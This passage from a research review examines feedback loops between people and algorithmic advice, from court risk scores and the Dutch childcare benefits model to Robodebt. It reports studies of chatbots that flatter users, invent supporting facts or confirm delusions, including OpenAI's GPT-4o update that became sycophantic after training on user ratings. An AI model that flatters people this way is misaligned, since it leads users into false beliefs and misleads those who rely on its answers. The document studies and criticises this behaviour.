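Judges may have aims that a risk score leaves out, whereas radiologists and the developers of screening software both want to find cancer. In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores for reoffending when sentencing people for certain crimes. The state wanted to keep many low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges could disregard the recommendations.

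*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) measured the influence of risk scores by comparing people just above and just below a cutoff, who are almost alike but for whom the guidelines recommend different sentences. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for an alternative to incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed qualifying, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The scores therefore affected sentencing, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one.

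Stevenson and Doleac compared changes over time between offenders to whom the risk scores applied and those to whom they did not. Incarceration of nonviolent offenders had not fallen. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and the two effects cancelled out. If the scores had helped judges identify the people most likely to reoffend, this shift in sentencing should have reduced crime, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

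Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. The table shows how the scores changed the treatment of young defendants relative to older ones, and what a simulation predicts would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation.

| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | Observed | With full compliance |
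|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that someone so young deserves another chance, so rejecting an accurate prediction is not underreliance here, as it would be in an experiment with known answers. Whether judicial discretion undermined the reform or protected young people from it depends on one's view of the purpose of sentencing. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for the young.

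The researchers also found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, so prison did not cancel out the benefit by making people more likely to offend. Weak prediction is a more plausible factor. Even the researchers' own model explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending, though it could still sort many defendants by risk.

Using the scores had no detectable effect on racial disparities across the state, but the estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants relative to white ones. Disparities grew in the courts where judges responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient with a white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same high score. Following advice selectively can therefore add to a bias in the advice.

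The reform was intended to lengthen sentences for sex offenders. High scores did lead to longer sentences, but sentences for the group as a whole became shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from political criticism for being lenient. In interviews, many judges said that releasing someone who goes on to reoffend is worse for them than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

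### Bail in Kentucky

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tested this idea of cover more directly. Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. According to the Minneapolis Fed, the version introduced in March 2011 gave defendants points for risk factors, and a total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The score was meant to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial.

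At first, judges could see the risk level but got no recommendation. In June 2011, a new policy recommended against setting money bail, a sum a defendant must post to leave jail, for anyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring method stayed the same, so better predictions cannot explain why a judge changed course after June.

Decisions without money bail became 50 per cent more common in low- and moderate-risk cases, relative to high-risk cases. Some of this increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the scores, because the policy also required them to consider the risk level. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After adjustment for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent among cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

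In a simpler check, lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, even though a judge hardly needed a score to see that they were low-risk. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation can shift part of the blame to it if a released defendant commits a crime. Black defendants benefited less, because judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for them than for white defendants with the same score.

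In Malik and Manzoor's model of a feedback loop in a housing market, sellers rely more on an estimate when it appears more accurate. But a judge who wants protection from blame may follow a recommendation without believing it, and might continue to do so even after learning that it is often wrong. Conversely, a judge who expects no blame for ignoring a score may stop looking at it even if it is accurate.

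The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory. But Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded in a brief that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied widely in how they responded. Both findings can be true because some defendants would have posted bail and gone home anyway. Dropping the requirement saved them money but didn't reduce the number of people in jail.

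Judges who released people with high scores also reduced the selective labels problem, because a later model could be trained on what those people did after release.

### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

Judges mostly departed from scores that were working as designed, but call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, sometimes saw faulty ones. These workers answer reports of child abuse and neglect and decide which to investigate. From 2016, they could see a score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records, that predicted how likely the authorities were to eventually remove the child from home. The default was to investigate reports with the highest scores, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to.

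A technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some of its inputs, so the displayed score was sometimes too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with those the model should have produced. The tool had changed the workers' decisions, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

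The workers had information that the score lacked, including what the caller had just told them. In the earlier model of correlation neglect, this means the two sources overlapped only partly, which gave the workers some chance of noticing a mistake. The physicians in the Pakistani trial could also check the advice against the written case, yet planted errors still appeared in many of their answers. The child-protection study shows that people in real jobs do not always defer to a machine, but it does not show how reliably they catch its errors.

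A "wrong" score here is one that differed from the model's intended output. De-Arteaga and her co-authors could identify such scores, but the intended output might also be wrong about the child. The model's target was removal from home, which is an official decision and therefore a proxy label, with the same weakness as the invented clinic's recorded diagnoses.

*Better Together?*, a later field experiment by Grimon and Mills, randomised whether child-protection workers saw an algorithm's risk score for a report. It measured hospital admissions for injuries, which come from outside the child-protection system and, like interval cancers, do not depend on whether a caseworker agreed with the algorithm. Children in the group with scores had fewer of these admissions. Serious injuries are rare, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The reduction did not come from investigating everyone with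 a high score, and the workers' notes suggest that having the score let them concentrate on other details of the report.

### Which parts of a loop the field studies observed

None of these studies followed a full loop that included retraining. MASAI and the trial by Grimon and Mills examined the link from advice to decisions and checked the results against outcomes that the advised decision did not define. The studies in Virginia, Kentucky and Allegheny County examined the same link without random assignment by the researchers. The colonoscopy studies covered part of the user path, from using AI to working without it.

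The most common finding in medicine was that people performed better while they had the advice, and the same was true in the child-protection trial. In Virginia's courts, the main findings were selective use of the advice and then declining use. Only the Polish study reported something like drift, and the cause remains uncertain. These results make rapid deskilling look less likely to be a general rule. They provide much less evidence about drift through retraining, which none of the studies was designed to detect.

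## Chatbots as repeated advisers

A chatbot's answer can depend on what its user already thinks, because people often state their opinion when they ask a question. The software in the colonoscopy studies, by contrast, marks the same growths whatever the doctor thinks. Chatbots tend to agree with or flatter their users at the expense of accuracy, which is called sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites one set of tests on medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7 per cent of cases after the user disagreed.

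Sycophancy can create a feedback loop within a single conversation. The user's opinion influences the answer, the answer seems to confirm the opinion, and the user states it more firmly in the next message. Sycophancy can also create a loop across versions of a chatbot. Users give high ratings to answers they like, the developer trains the next version on those ratings, and that version produces more answers of the same kind.

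### How agreement can mislead a rational user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback loop within a conversation. The user in the model is an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

Suppose a user is undecided about whether a vaccine is safe, and in fact it is. Each relevant fact has a 60 per cent chance of favouring safety if the vaccine is safe and a 40 per cent chance if it is dangerous. In every round she says either that the vaccine is safe or that it is dangerous, and the more strongly she believes a view, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot has two facts available and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one mentions whatever will most strengthen the view she has just stated, even if it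 has to make something up.

She says she thinks the vaccine is dangerous, and the chatbot mentions a severe allergic reaction. She assumes that it chose the fact at random, so her new belief that the vaccine is dangerous is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6.

Each unfavourable fact a user hears multiplies her odds on a false claim by 1.5, and each favourable one divides them by 1.5. Once she has heard 12 more unfavourable facts than favourable ones, she is over 99 per cent sure of the false claim. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral.

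An impartial chatbot would lead a user to a false belief in fewer than 1 per cent of conversations. A chatbot that always invents support for her view does so half the time, depending on which view she happens to state first.

A chatbot can also cause spirals without saying anything false. If it always picks the more flattering of two true facts about the vaccine, it can find an unfavourable one 64 per cent of the time when the user says the vaccine is dangerous, but has to mention one only 16 per cent of the time when she says it is safe. While she is undecided, these average out to 40 per cent, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But once she has heard three more unfavourable facts than favourable ones, she is 77 per cent sure that the vaccine is dangerous and usually says so. The chance that the next fact is unfavourable is then 53 per cent, so she is more likely to move further from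 the truth than back towards it. Under these rules, about 15 per cent of conversations would end in a catastrophic spiral if they could go on indefinitely.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, from 0 to 100 per cent of replies. They warned some of the simulated users, who knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but had to work out how often this one was sycophantic. The table shows when spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

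| | User assumes the chatbot is impartial | User knows it may be sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot may invent facts | At every level from 10% | From 10% to 50% |
| Chatbot mentions only true facts | From 10% | From 20% |

Warnings greatly reduced the number of spirals. When most replies were sycophantic, warned users noticed that the chatbot kept agreeing with them and stopped giving its replies much weight. But they had more trouble with a chatbot that selectively mentioned true information than with one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to distinguish from ordinary evidence.

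The user in this model reasons perfectly but has no other source of information, such as a doctor or a newspaper. A few independent facts could end the spiral early. Chandra and colleagues regard her as an upper limit on how well real people could resist the spiral, but people who give a chatbot too little weight may resist it better. If she gave the chatbot's advice the same weight that workers in ChatBench gave GPT-4o's, she would need to hear 40 more unfavourable facts than favourable ones, instead of 12.

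*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) suggests that long conversations can also go wrong because a chatbot generates each reply from text that includes its earlier ones. An early guess about what the user wants can therefore persist despite the user's objections. In Yao's example, an exhausted employee repeatedly refuses to write a report, and the chatbot responds to each refusal with an easier way to write it. The argument is conceptual, and the paper presents no data.

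### A guessing game and a quarrel

Batista and Griffiths tested whether people become more confident without getting closer to the truth. They told 557 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After the opening 2-4-6, the sequences came from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people in such experiments often guess a narrower rule, such as "even numbers increasing by 2". The sequence 8-10-12 fits both rules, but 2-8-14 fits only the true one.

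The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions in each of five groups.

| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The remaining group had a chatbot with instructions to praise participants' thinking, and 11.8 per cent of them found the rule.

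With no special instructions, the chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. People became slightly more confident, although about 94 per cent of them were wrong. People given random sequences became far less confident and found the rule five times as often, though most still missed it. They were also more likely to drop out before giving a final confidence rating (16 per cent did, compared with 2 per cent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed), so the difference in confidence is less reliable than its size suggests.

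Batista and Griffiths also prove that if examples come from the user's own hypothesis, conversation does not bring a population of rational users any closer to the truth on average. For example, suppose the first sequence leaves everyone 30 per cent sure of the right rule and 70 per cent sure of a wrong one. After a long conversation, everyone would feel that they had learned something, but only about 30 per cent would be certain of the right rule. The other 70 per cent or so would be certain of the wrong one.

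Participants in the number game had no reason to care which rule was right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people on advice about interpersonal conflicts, including real ones from participants' own lives. According to Batista and Griffiths, sycophantic AI made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more and considered them less biased.

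This could start another feedback loop outside the conversation. If a woman refuses to apologise to her sister because a chatbot took her side, and her sister gets angrier, the anger may look to her like more evidence that she was right. But the experiments measured what people intended to do, so they can't show whether this happens.

### Signs of influence in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations and summarize the patterns they found.

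A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest for three kinds of what the paper calls disempowerment potential, using the levels none, mild, moderate and severe. The table gives examples of the moderate and severe levels.

| Potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted view of reality | Claude supports a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or gives invented information |
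| Distorted value judgements | The user regularly asks Claude to judge right and wrong | The user relies on Claude for moral judgements in general |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over some important decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) were rated as having severe potential for a distorted view of reality, the most common of the severe ratings. About 1 in 6,000 were rated as having severe potential for distorted actions, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. Moderate or severe ratings of any kind applied to about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health, but less than 1 per cent of those about software.

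Most of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' view of reality resembled the loop in Chandra and colleagues' model. Users asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and users built on it, so their beliefs became more elaborate. Claude seldom made up facts. More often, it agreed with what the user already believed or expressed certainty about something it couldn't know, and the most common subject was what another person was thinking. When users asked for moral verdicts or scripts to follow, this pattern usually continued throughout the conversation.

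More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a "moderate" counts as a match for a "mild" or a "severe". A model from the Claude family may also overlook some of the faults that Claude has as an adviser.

### What a transcript leaves out

"Potential" in these ratings means a conversation could lead someone astray. To find conversations that had done so, Sharma and colleagues looked for users who said they had acted on a false belief or who regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found signs of a distorted view of reality in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Most users in the first group still held the belief when the conversation ended.

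The researchers consider these figures a likely lower bound, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. But the figures could also be too high. If the model wrongly flagged just 2 in every 10,000 conversations for a distorted view of reality, those mistakes would account for about 40 per cent of the cases it found.

A transcript usually doesn't show what happened next. If a man asks whether his partner is manipulating him and Claude tells him to leave, the record may not show whether he left, talked to a friend first or ignored the advice. Even if the researchers knew that he left, they would have only his account of the relationship and couldn't tell whether his partner really was manipulative. They also analysed each conversation separately, so they could not see whether the same person came back a week later with a firmer belief.

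An earlier analysis by Anthropic seems more reassuring. Anthropic started from about 4.5 million conversations and found that people who came to Claude for coaching, counselling, companionship or personal advice typically expressed more positive feelings as the conversation went on. It took this as a sign that Claude does not reinforce negative patterns. But a user may also feel better because Claude has just confirmed their suspicions, so researchers cannot use improved mood to tell good advice from flattery.

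### From users' ratings to the next version

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. The share was below average when there were signs that a distorted value judgement or action had actually occurred, probably because those signs often included regret.

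Users can rate an answer only on what they know at the time. Someone who gets a confident but wrong explanation of their boss's motives will probably find it helpful, and may not learn of the error for months.

In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025. It also became more common within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the rise. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any single cause. Users may have had less reason to complain about ordinary failures. If 3 of 100 rated conversations are worrying and 25 of the others drop out of the sample because the model makes fewer coding mistakes, the worrying share rises from 3 to 4 per cent without any change in how people use the chatbot for personal advice.

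If a developer trains a model on ratings of its answers, high ratings for harmful answers can lead the model to produce more of them. OpenAI said this contributed to a failure in April 2025, when it released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT.

Developers often train chatbots with reward signals, which are scores that determine which answers training favours. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the 25 April update to ChatGPT added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

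User ratings can be a useful signal but favour flattery when given too much weight. In an invented example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20 per cent of the total score, the honest answer wins by 0.68 to 0.58. At 50 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the release. Its automated tests did not detect it. Staff also try out new models in informal sessions called "vibe checks", which are meant to catch what other tests miss (OpenAI, quoted in Willison, 2025). Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off. But they had been told to focus on tone and style, with no specific mention of sycophancy, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI released the model anyway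 because a trial with a small number of users had gone well.

That trial wasn't an independent check. One measure OpenAI uses in such trials is the share of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had used to train the update, so a model that had learned to please users would do well. Similarly, the vendor in the invented clinic judges a model by its agreement with the records used to train it.

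OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The episode is good evidence that a developer can create this feedback loop by accident and break it when users complain. It is weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison that separates their effects. Users complained quickly because the flattery was obvious, and milder flattery might have continued to earn good ratings.

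Training on ratings doesn't always have this effect. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a preference model to choose between them. A preference model predicts which answers people would prefer, and this one had also been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness. The answers it chose were about as likely as randomly chosen ones to take over the user's judgement, so it didn't share the bias in the raw ratings, but it did little to protect users from such answers.

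### The lock-in hypothesis

OpenAI's loop affected the style of the answers. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a similar loop could affect what a whole population believes. Models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to other people, and then learn the reinforced beliefs again. According to the hypothesis, people eventually settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

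In one mathematical model, *n* people try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person repeatedly takes their own measurements, which are noisy but right on average. A single AI system combines everyone's opinions and reports the result back to them. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂, where a λ₂ of 1 would mean treating it as equal to their own. Nobody accounts for the AI's opinion already including theirs, an error called correlation neglect.

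The outcome depends on the product *n*λ₁λ₂. Suppose 100 people give the AI a weight of 0.05 and it gives each of them 0.1. The product is 0.5, so evidence that people pass to the AI comes back to them at half strength, then at a quarter, and keeps fading. New measurements gradually bring everyone to the truth. If people give the AI a weight of 0.2 instead, the product is 2. Old evidence then comes back at twice its strength, then four times, and soon outweighs anything people can still measure. They all become certain of a value that depends on the random errors in their early measurements. Qiu and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the product is greater than 1.

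The condition is easy to meet with many users if λ₁ stays the same as *n* grows. But an AI that treated a thousand opinions together as no more informative than one person's would give each a weight of 1/1,000. The product would then equal λ₂, and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. The model also assumes that people never talk to each other and never change how much they trust the AI, even when their measurements keep contradicting it.

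Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, which exchanged opinions on four political and social questions with an "authority" based on the same model. In every run, the group converged on an extreme position. But the group consisted of language models with instructions about how much to trust the authority, so the result may not apply to people.

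The researchers looked for evidence from people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted concepts related to morality, politics or religion from users' messages and measured how varied they were. If the hypothesis is right, variety should fall over time, and fall faster after a switch to a model version trained on newer human data.

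Evidence for the first prediction was mixed, as variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The second prediction had more support. On the researchers' main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could examine, although other measures gave less consistent results for one of them. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

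Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why variety fell. One possible reason is that people use a new version for different tasks. The data also show which subjects people mentioned, not what they believed about them, so a user could write about fewer political subjects while holding the same opinions. And the data don't show that the newer versions had learned those subjects from earlier users, which a closed feedback loop would require.

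### When colleagues stop checking

People can also influence each other's reliance on AI directly, without a model being retrained. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) conjecture that one person's AI-supported certainty about politics could lower the standard of evidence for a whole household, including those who never use a chatbot.

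*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Ahana Biswas, 2026) simulates a similar process among 400 users of an AI assistant. In each of 100 rounds, every user does a task alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or checks it, choosing whichever option seems to offer the best result for the effort, with some randomness. Users who check an answer learn how good it was. Those who accept it unchecked get a vaguer impression that is too favourable, so a population that stops checking no longer learns about the AI's mistakes.

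Biswas then added social proof, which makes accepting answers unchecked more attractive as more of a user's contacts do it. In a simplified case, users can only accept or check, and at first they find the two equally attractive, so half of them accept. With a moderate level of social proof (0.3 on the paper's scale), the share who accept rises to 82 per cent in the next round, then to 92 and 94, where it roughly levels off. This happens even though the AI hasn't improved and nobody has new evidence about it.

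In the full simulation, with a poor AI and hard tasks, users checked 29 per cent of the time without social proof and 0.2 per cent of the time when it was strongest. Letting users see only how well the AI had worked for others made their opinions of the AI more alike but did not change the average level of overreliance.

At the moderate level of social proof, simulated users checked the AI's answers 4 per cent of the time. Making checking easier raised this to 12 per cent, while making colleagues' checks highly visible raised it to 100 per cent. These figures depend on how strongly users follow each other, which Biswas chose rather than measured. The simulation also keeps the AI's quality fixed, so it omits any effect unchecked answers might have if they became training data.

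Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, and the workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI for a task. Workers reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more when they were confident in their own. They also described a shift in their thinking towards verifying information, fitting the AI's answers into their work and overseeing the task.

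The survey fits Biswas's assumption that trust reduces checking, but it does not show which causes which. Someone may check less because they trust the AI, or trust it because they have never checked closely enough to find an error. Checking less may also be sensible if the AI is good at the task, and the survey did not measure whether the work was correct. People also can't report an influence they haven't noticed. Many of the analysts in the farm trial would probably have said in a survey that they had thought for themselves.

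## Case reports of decisions that drifted

Inquiries and court cases, unlike surveys and chatbot transcripts, sometimes show what happened after people acted on a system's output, because investigators can question officials, read internal documents and compare decisions with what turned out to be true. But these investigations usually begin only after something has gone badly wrong, and the organisations involved have reasons to defend themselves or blame the software.

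### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Netherlands pays childcare benefits in advance and reclaims the money from parents who turn out not to qualify. From April 2013 to November 2019, officials used a risk classification model to choose which new or changed claims for childcare and rent benefits would be reviewed by hand. They aimed to catch mistakes and misuse before parents ran up large debts. Instead, the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), and the affair brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021.

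*Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, November 2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, gives the fullest description of the model. The ministry sent two more letters under the same title, in December 2021 and April 2022.

Each month, the model scored every claim from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of claims scored below 0.2. Staff reviewed as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for. Parents did not get the new or increased payment until the review was over, and some waited months.

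The inputs included the parent's income and existing benefit debts, whether they had a partner, the number of children, and the type of childcare and its distance from home. Until October 2018, the childcare model also gave parents a higher score if they didn't have Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this unlawful and discriminatory. Another input was the age of the parent's citizen service number, which the model's documentation describes as a way to tell how long someone had been in the country.

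Reviewers, not the model, decided who got benefits, and they knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection. They couldn't defer to a score they hadn't seen, so the simplest form of automation bias is ruled out. But their reviews were a poor check on the model. As the ministry's December letter explains, until October 2019 staff applied the law so strictly that one missing document or a small unpaid part of the parent's own contribution could make the whole claim count as wrong. The authorities could then stop the benefit and demand repayment.

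### Did the results feed back into the selection?

The ministry's letters confirm that the developers first trained the model on claims that staff had already judged correct or incorrect, and then kept adding new examples, including claims the model had selected. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes the result as a "discriminatory loop" that flagged people without Dutch nationality more often. It remains uncertain whether the added examples made the selection worse over time.

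Checking more claims from foreign parents need not have made the Dutch model rate them as riskier, because it also learned from claims that turned out to be correct. The urn model of policing, by contrast, counts only the crimes that patrols find. Suppose staff review 500 claims from foreign parents and 100 from Dutch parents, and 10 per cent of each group's claims are wrong. Counting only the errors, 50 against 10, would make the foreign parents look five times as risky. A model that also learns from the 450 and 90 correct claims can estimate the same error rate for both groups.

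The ministry reports that the nationality input lost influence as the model received more examples of correct claims from people without Dutch nationality, and that staff eventually removed it. The developers also used some claims that staff had picked at random, which could reveal errors among people the model rated as low-risk.

The random sample may not have been enough. It corrects for how cases were chosen but not for how they were judged, because the ministry describes no more lenient standard for those claims. If foreign parents found the forms harder, as benefits staff believed, a strict reviewer would reject more of their claims in any sample. As in the invented clinic, the recorded verdict was a proxy label, so the model would then correctly predict who was likely to make a mistake on a form, and the authorities would treat those people as suspected fraudsters.

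The declining influence of nationality is also ambiguous. According to the December letter, a new input could make an older one irrelevant by carrying similar information. The age of the citizen service number may have made nationality irrelevant in this way, though the letters don't establish this.

Cases also entered the training data through a watch-list that fraud staff compiled by hand. The ministry could not explain why they listed some suspects and not others. Staff reviewed every claim or change that listed people submitted, often for years, and the developers trained the model on the verdicts. A parent who was listed by mistake and reported five changes in working hours could therefore add five examples, all judged by the same strict standard.

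Showing that the loop made selection worse would require evidence that the gap between groups grew beyond any real difference in their error rates. The available analysis compares groups but doesn't track that gap across successive versions of the model. According to the ministry's April letter, about 79,000 people had a claim reviewed after the model selected it between 2014 and 2019, and single parents, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among them. Some of this over-representation may have existed from the first month. For example, people on low incomes receive the largest benefits, so their claims may have stood out anyway. The ministry concluded only that it could not rule out bias.

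There is therefore evidence of a feedback loop in the data, but it is unclear how much of the harm the loop caused. Amnesty International does not claim that the model caused all of it. Many parents came under suspicion through group investigations of childcare providers. The ministry first told parliament that these investigations had not used the model. In April 2022 it corrected itself, saying that a team involved in launching them had received the model's risk scores.

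### How the Dutch model escaped correction

While the model was in use, officials evaluated its technical performance, how staff handled the selected claims and how much money the reviews brought in. The ministry admits that they gave too little thought to the model's purpose and overall results. The money was a particularly bad guide because, according to Amnesty International, the tax authorities had to recover enough from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of finding them, so a wrongly reclaimed benefit counted as a success.

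The deputy national ombudsman questioned the use of nationality in 2013. After an explanation from the benefits office, he concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. Nobody appears to have examined that effect properly until late 2019, when an advisory committee asked who had the 1,000 highest scores. By then, parents, lawyers, journalists and whistle-blowers had made the wider scandal public.

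Officials stopped using the model for reasons other than the discovery of its errors. They stopped running it in November 2019 because they needed the reviewers to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints, and shut it down for good in July 2020 because it did not meet data protection rules.

### Robodebt: a fixed rule that survived its critics

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused similar harm without any machine learning. It was meant to recover overpayments from welfare recipients who had earned more than they reported. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) describes how the scheme took a person's annual income from the tax office, used it to calculate fortnightly earnings and issued debt notices automatically.

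Suppose a woman earns $26,000 between July and December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. Averaging spreads her income over the year's 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each. She correctly reports earning nothing while on benefits, but the calculation makes it look as if she hid $13,000. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but many people who need benefits for part of a year have uneven earnings. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable", in a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

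Officials had used averaging before. According to BTW Media, Robodebt differed in its scale, its online process and the expectation that recipients would supply their old pay details themselves. Relying on recipients for these details affected which errors came to light. People could dispute a debt if they had their old payslips, but those who had lost them might just pay, which would make an incorrect debt hard to distinguish from a correct one.

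Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which from 2016 made a series of decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging. On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney gave the first of five detailed rulings that the scheme was unlawful. After a change of government, a minister said there had been at least 424 relevant tribunal cases (Department of Social Services, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, transcript).

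These rulings could help the people who had appealed, but the department did not apply their reasoning to anyone else. It could have changed the rule, or appealed to the tribunal's second tier if it thought the rulings were wrong. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission as saying that the department instead "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". An appeal would also have made the cases public. Without one, other people who received the same kind of notice had little chance of learning that the tribunal had already rejected it.

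Information also got lost inside the government. A former manager of the appeals branch told the Royal Commission that its 400 staff could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions each year. She had not read legal advice from 2014 that averaging would be unlawful. The proposal to Cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging to determine entitlement, according to Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

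The scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, and several people took their own lives while officials were pursuing them for false debts. It took a Federal Court case to establish publicly that the scheme was unlawful. The Australian Government later accepted that institutional checks should have stopped it much earlier.

Robodebt is not strictly an example of drift, since the rule was as wrong at the start as at the end and no debt changed how the system calculated the next one. But it shows that ground truth cannot correct a system if the people who run it are free to ignore it. In Australia, a competent independent body repeatedly identified the error and told the department, whereas in the invented clinic nobody knows about the 20 missed heart failure cases.

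### Zillow's home-buying business

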